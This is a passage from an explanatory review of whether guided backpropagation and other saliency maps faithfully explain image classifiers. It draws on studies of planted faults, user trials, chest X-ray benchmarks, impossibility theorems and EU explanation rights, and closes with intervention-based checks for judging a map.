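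0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

A cat covered in elephant skin is an unusual picture, so it helps to also test the classifier on the close-up of fur. If it answers "cat", it doesn't need the outline. Research cited by Sixt and colleagues shows that real convolutional networks have classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The guided map of that picture would probably still outline a cat, even though the map is meant to explain the answer "elephant".

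### Networks with known faults

Researchers can get around not knowing the correct explanation by deliberately introducing a fault and checking whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), using faults in the training data, the network's weights and the images the network receives after training.

| Where the fault lies | What the researchers did | What the maps revealed |
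|---|---|---|
| Training data | Put all birds against the sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | All methods gave some importance to the background |
| Training data | Gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as with the correct label |
| Weights | Randomised VGG-16 from the last layer to the first | Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several related methods missed the damage to later layers |
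| Images after training | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | Maps often looked similar to those from a network trained on clothes |

In the first experiment, the network was 97 per cent accurate on backgrounds without animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues drew a map for a background alone, removed the area where the animal would be, and compared the result with the map for the complete picture. The average structural similarity (SSIM) over 190 images ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the 15 methods, and was 0.82 for guided backpropagation.

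For guided backpropagation, this score is weak evidence that the map revealed the fault. A method that copied the whole photograph would also score well, because the bamboo would appear in its map whether or not the network used it. A more informative test would compare this network's map with one for the same picture from a second network that had learned to ignore backgrounds. If the bamboo appeared only in the first network's map, that would be a sign of the fault.

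For the mislabelled images, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from networks trained with the correct and the incorrect label for the same image. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods, so even the true gradient helped little in finding wrong labels. The two networks may have processed the image in nearly the same way, because a single label is a tiny part of the training data.

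With pictures of clothes, guided backpropagation had an average SSIM of 0.80 to 0.82, the second highest of the 15 methods in each of the three comparisons. Its maps also agreed somewhat on the order of the pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the network trained on digits, 0.08 for the one trained on birds and dogs, and 0.25 for the one trained on ImageNet. The gradient's rank correlation was close to zero in all three comparisons. Someone who saw a clear drawing of a shirt in one of these maps would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned only digits.

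### When people judge the network

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience with machine learning. Each question showed photographs of four dog breeds with the network's predictions and attribution maps. Participants rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

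The five networks were a normal one, one with a random last layer, one trained on random labels, one that had learned to associate each breed with a background, and a normal one given breeds it had never seen. In the fourth network's training set, for example, every beagle stood in front of a canyon. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues chose these methods partly because they had done well in randomisation tests, so the study did not include guided backpropagation.

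Participants firmly rejected the network with the random last layer, the one trained on random labels, and the one given unfamiliar breeds. They rejected them mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps, so these faults could be found without an explanation method.

The network that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge. The test photographs had the same misleading backgrounds, so its predictions were presumably mostly correct, and participants had to find the fault from the maps. Its median rating was 2 with the gradient and SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for the normal network. With integrated gradients, both networks had a median rating of 3, and the faulty network had a slightly higher average, at 3.05 against 2.81.

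Most participants said that the faulty network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The lower ratings with the gradient and SmoothGrad suggest that this mismatch had some influence. However, some participants still recommended the network, and the group did not reject it as clearly as the others. For the normal network, 30 per cent of participants with the gradient and 40 per cent with SmoothGrad said their reason was that the maps matched their expectations.

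Judging a guided map this way is risky, because its outline of a beagle could match the viewer's expectations even if the network relied mostly on the canyon. The study does not show how often people would make this mistake, because its participants saw no guided maps. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. People might pay more attention to the maps in a task they knew nothing about.

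### Predicting what a model will do

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants artificial curves, so that recognising objects could not help them. A hidden peak or valley determined each curve's class, and a heat map marked the part of the curve that had supposedly led an AI to its answer. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

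Baer and colleagues used no actual AI, so they knew exactly which part of each curve mattered. They gave each participant heat maps that overlapped that part by a fixed amount. The maps looked equally smooth and clear at every level of overlap.

| Overlap with the correct part | Average correct predictions | Participants who described the correct pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
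| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Compared with fully correct maps, accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points at 70 per cent overlap and by 16.5 points at 55 per cent. These are large effects (0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations) for a change that nobody could see in the style of the maps. The result at 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive.

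The experiment is good evidence that correct explanations can help people predict a model, although many participants stayed close to chance even with fully correct maps. Participants' own ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task with fictional shapes, where people made fewer correct predictions as noise rose but felt just as able to predict the system.

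Baer and colleagues moved the highlight to the wrong place, whereas a guided backpropagation map often highlights the right object no matter which class it is meant to explain. We therefore cannot tell from their results how much a class-insensitive map would mislead people. Studies with photographs come closer to testing this, but people in them can often guess the answer without the map.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments with 1,150 online participants and three sets of images. In each of three sessions, participants saw five examples of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. They did worse with uninformative explanations than with none. The experiments appear to be those of Colin and colleagues. According to Baer and colleagues, that work showed no clear link between a method's score on the usual measures of correctness and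 how well people predicted the classifier's output. For some of the image sets, people did worse with the methods that scored better. The methods' maps also differed in complexity, so correctness may not have been the cause.

LRP, which is often similarly insensitive to later layers, also had mixed results with users. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new images.

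### Doctors and attribution maps

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' perceptions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and excessive reliance was less clear. To find out whether maps cause overtrust, a study has to compare clinicians who see them with clinicians who see only the AI's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

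People do not always like attribution maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave them the lowest average score of all the explanation techniques. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another said the maps highlighted obvious anatomical boundaries more than the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

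These surgeons were more critical than many participants in other studies, but they too compared the maps with what they expected or needed to see. A map that leaves out the dangerous areas might accurately show that the network does not use them. If so, the surgeons would be right to worry about the network, and replacing the map with one that highlighted those areas would only hide the problem.

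## What such a map can and cannot justify

People use attribution maps to support claims about a model, such as that a classifier used the right evidence for one image, that it ignores an accidental cue, or that it is ready for use in a hospital. An organisation may also give someone a map to explain a decision about them. A map is evidence for a claim only if it would have looked different had the claim been false. Guided maps hardly change when the class or the later layers change, so they cannot support a claim that depends on either.

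### The right evidence for one case

Suppose a network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and the guided map outlines a cloudy patch in one lung. The outline shows that the patch excited some of the network's filters, but not that the network reported pneumonia because of the patch. The map would probably look much the same if the patch had lowered the score for pneumonia, or if the later layers had responded to something else.

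Medical papers present outlines as evidence. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes an MRI tumour classifier whose saliency maps showed the tumour's contours. Those maps used the gradient, but a guided backpropagation map would probably show the same contours whether or not the later layers used them. Clinicians may also prefer guided backpropagation maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated the method highly.

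Arun and colleagues tested eight methods, including guided backpropagation, on two collections of chest X-rays with marked areas of disease. They measured how well each pixel's score predicted whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. As a baseline, they averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation images and used the result for every patient.

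| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Guided backpropagation did about as well as the average picture for collapsed lungs and worse for pneumonia, even though the average picture uses neither a classifier nor the patient's X-ray. Arun and colleagues also compared guided maps from the trained network with maps from a network with random weights. The trained network's maps were better for collapsed lungs, but there was no significant difference for pneumonia (p = 0.6). This does not prove that the two were equally good for pneumonia, but whatever success the guided maps had there could have come from the X-ray alone.

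A poor score for location does not prove that a map is unfaithful. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube implies a collapsed lung, but much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would score badly.

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark that compares maps with radiologists. As *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes it, radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a map scores a hit if its most representative point falls inside the outline. Radiologists also took the test. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 520 findings from the benchmark. The radiologists scored a hit on 88.8 per cent of them, and Grad-CAM, applied to a convolutional network, scored a hit on 57.5 per cent.

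*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks using five attribution methods. In some cases, a network classified well but its maps had almost no precision inside the annotated area. Either the network relied on something else or the method misrepresented what the network used, and we cannot tell which from the maps alone.

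### No reliance on a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. To show that a network ignores all such cues, a map would have to reveal any cue the network used, including cues nobody had thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to new images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how many switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer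 than 10 per cent did for every cue and class.

They then compared maps by SSIM. The table gives the range of average scores across the three tasks when the cue was a tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.51–0.71 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.42–0.76 | 0.61–0.81 |
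| Both networks' maps of the same tagged image | 0.46–0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Both networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |

Guided backpropagation was the best of the four attribution methods at highlighting the tag when the network was faulty. This is compatible with its insensitivity to later layers, because training on tagged images can teach the early filters to respond to the tag. But it also highlighted the tag when the network did not use the tag. For the dogs, it scored 0.88 with the faulty network and 0.81 with the normal one, so a bright tag in the map would be weak evidence of a fault. The gradient was no better at distinguishing the two networks, and its score for the dogs was higher with the normal network (0.76) than with the faulty one (0.71).

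The last row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary images. No attribution method can highlight the tag in these images, because they don't contain it. The faulty network's guided maps were also rather similar to the normal network's, so they gave little warning. The gradient maps differed more, but a developer would not know from a difference in speckle to look for a tag.

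All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Guided backpropagation is poorly suited to this cue because it mainly draws edges, which blurring removes.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate networks on the five-point scale from their 2020 study of dog classifiers, where 5 is best. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, participants gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw explanations. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps still gave it a median rating of 3. The median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a class's score depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance. The study did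 not include guided maps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be able to detect it. But even if one method succeeds, a clean guided backpropagation map would not prove that a network has no hidden cues.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue to draw maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class the cue predicts. Choosing that class helps little with guided backpropagation, because its map for that class will resemble its maps for the other classes.

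### Readiness for use

Whether a network is fit for deployment depends on how often and how badly it will be wrong where people will use it. The map of one image can't show an error rate. A map might still help if it looked different when the prediction was wrong, since doctors could then catch individual errors.

To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, then ran them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding was present. Depending on the site and the network, between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive decisions were wrong.

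For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's total score that fell in the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. An evenly spread map gets 1. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct report has a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they calculated the same probability using the network's margin, the distance between its logit and the threshold for reporting a finding.

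| Test site | Concentration of the Grad-CAM map | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the convolutional network, the map did not help spot false reports at the two American sites. In Hanoi it helped, but less than the margin did. When Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector at the NIH and used it in Hanoi, adding the map made the detector worse, because the relation between a plausible map and a correct report had reversed.

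The Grad-CAM maps in this study did depend on the later layers. When Chapagai and colleagues reset the final layer, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to 0.030. But a map can be faithful without revealing errors. They point out that in a network that averages its last feature maps before the final layer, a class activation map only spreads the logit over the positions in the image. If the logit is wrong, the map faithfully shows where the wrong logit came from. A guided map lacks even this connection to the logit, so there is no reason to expect it to reveal errors any better.

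Some failures also have causes that no attribution map describes. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs (oedema) well above those without it. But the threshold chosen at the NIH was far too high for Stanford's X-rays, so the network reported only 0.8 per cent of oedema cases, down from 42.4 per cent. Stanford could discover this only by testing the network on the hospital's own labelled X-rays.

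### A reason for the person affected

Suppose a university uses a classifier to detect cheating in webcam pictures, and accuses a student based on its output. It sends her the picture with a guided backpropagation map that outlines her face and a phone on the desk. She wants to know what counted against her, and whether the result would have been different without the phone. She can't learn either from the map, because the map for "not cheating" would probably outline the same things.

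Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people in this position a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems that monitor students during tests. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Many medical image classifiers count as high-risk under a different annex, because they are medical devices, so Article 86 does not cover them.

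Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The postponement may not cover the right in Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would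 not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. If the company that made the assessment says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The judgment comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, because a false account of the procedure cannot describe what the company actually applied. Article 86 is less explicit, but on any natural reading an explanation of the main elements of a decision would also have to be true. Neither text uses the term "faithful" or sets a test for it. A convincing picture that stays the same for the opposite decision would not satisfy either one.

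Few maps provide the information about different data that the Court suggested. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from the causal question of how changing a feature would change the prediction. They say that most attribution methods show this only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. To answer the student's question, the university could remove the phone from the picture and run the classifier again.

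### Why passing a randomisation test is not enough

Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test of Arun and colleagues. They randomised the network from the top down until every layer was random, then compared the final map with the original. A method passed if these two maps were less alike than the trained network's maps of two different X-rays were, on average over 50 pairs. This was probably an easy standard for guided backpropagation, because chest X-rays resemble one another and so do drawings of their edges. The test also randomised the early layers, on which guided maps do depend. The true gradient failed the same test on X-rays of collapsed lungs, perhaps because its speckled maps of different patients were already so unlike each other that randomising the weights could hardly produce a larger difference.

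Even a stricter randomisation test would not be enough to justify a claim about a network's behaviour, because these tests only measure whether a map changes when the weights do. To justify such a claim, a map has to distinguish networks that behave in the claimed way from networks that do not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot do this in general.

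The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

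Three models with one feature each show the problem. Each model in this table follows straight lines between the values shown and extends the last line beyond 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score of the feature | Effect of raising the feature above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
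| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

In all three models, the output differs by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness forces the score to be 1. Someone who knows only the score cannot tell whether raising the feature would increase the output, reduce it or leave it unchanged. By linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of two possible behaviours near the input. The user looks at the scores and decides which behaviour the model has. The specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models with one behaviour, and the sensitivity is the lowest among all models with the other. For any complete and linear method,

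specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the class of models includes functions like those in the table, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. On the three image datasets, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

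The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is a reliable test of whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. The theorem also does not cover guided backpropagation, because guided scores are not complete. But the two-pixel example showed that guided backpropagation can give the same map for opposite behaviours.

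*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features. To avoid this problem, it proposes scoring groups of features together. This makes sense for images, where the pixels of a tag or a phone matter as a group.

### Four checks for a justification

Anyone who wants to use a map as evidence about a model should first try to show that the map is uninformative.

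| Check | What to do | Result that counts against the map |
|---|---|---|
| Another class | Draw the map for a class that the network rejected | The two maps look the same |
| Random weights | Randomise only the later layers and redraw the map | The map hardly changes |
| Edge detector | Run one on the same images and score its drawings in the same way | It does as well as the map |
| Intervention on the input | Remove the highlighted feature, or add it to other images, and run the network again | The logit hardly changes |

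Some medical networks have a single output, such as a logit for pneumonia, so there is no other class to explain. A researcher can instead explain the negative of the logit, which reverses every sign in the true gradient. If a guided backpropagation map outlines the same patch for the logit and its negative, which support opposite conclusions, the outline cannot explain the diagnosis.

The first three checks can only rule a map out. Random noise would pass the first two, and the edge-detector check shows only that the map contains more than edges. An intervention tests the claim about the network directly, without needing a map. If a researcher suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag, they can paste the tag onto untagged X-rays and count how many predictions switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify their faulty networks.

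Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, used only interventions to explain a network that predicts muscle-related back pain from three-dimensional ultrasound scans of 113 people. They masked one of six tissue layers at a time, ran the network again and recorded the change in the logit. In ordinary ultrasound images, masking the deep fascial membrane had the largest effect, with a score of 0.420 compared with 0.279 for muscle. When they divided each score by the layer's volume, muscle scored lowest, so its apparent importance came largely from its size. An intervention on a photograph needs a similar control, such as masking an equally large area elsewhere.

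Zeng and colleagues also gave the network random weights, and the average score fell more than a thousandfold. Their method ranked the layers by their effect on the output better than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did. The comparison favoured their method, because the test, like the method, removed and added layers. Masking can also create unfamiliar images, as in occlusion tests, so it is best to try more than one way of removing a feature.

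Interventions can become expensive when nobody knows what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random changes are enough to find out whether a model responds to a feature. If the changes cover a range δ, the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and a response of size ε matters, then n runs detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of about 92 per cent for a single pixel. For ten pixels that can all vary independently, reaching 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing a specific suspicion, such as a tag in the corner, takes only one or two runs per image.

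### What the maps are still good for

A guided map can give a developer reason to suspect that the network relies on a particular patch. It shows which patches pass the early filters and reach units higher in the network. If a tag or ruler beside a skin lesion is sharply drawn, the developer can test it by removing it from the image and running the network again. A patch missing from the map is less informative, because the backward ReLU may have deleted its signal.

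Researchers can also use the maps to compare the early layers of two networks, as Itazuri and colleagues did with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. They can still use them as Springenberg and colleagues intended, to picture the pattern in an image that activates a particular unit. This works best in the lower layers.

The map's resemblance to the input can help reveal errors in how the software prepared the image, because the map is computed from the image the network received, after the software cropped, resized and recoloured the original file. If the software cut off half of the lung or turned the X-ray upside down, the guided map will show half a lung or an upside-down chest. Looking at the processed image would reveal the same mistake more easily.
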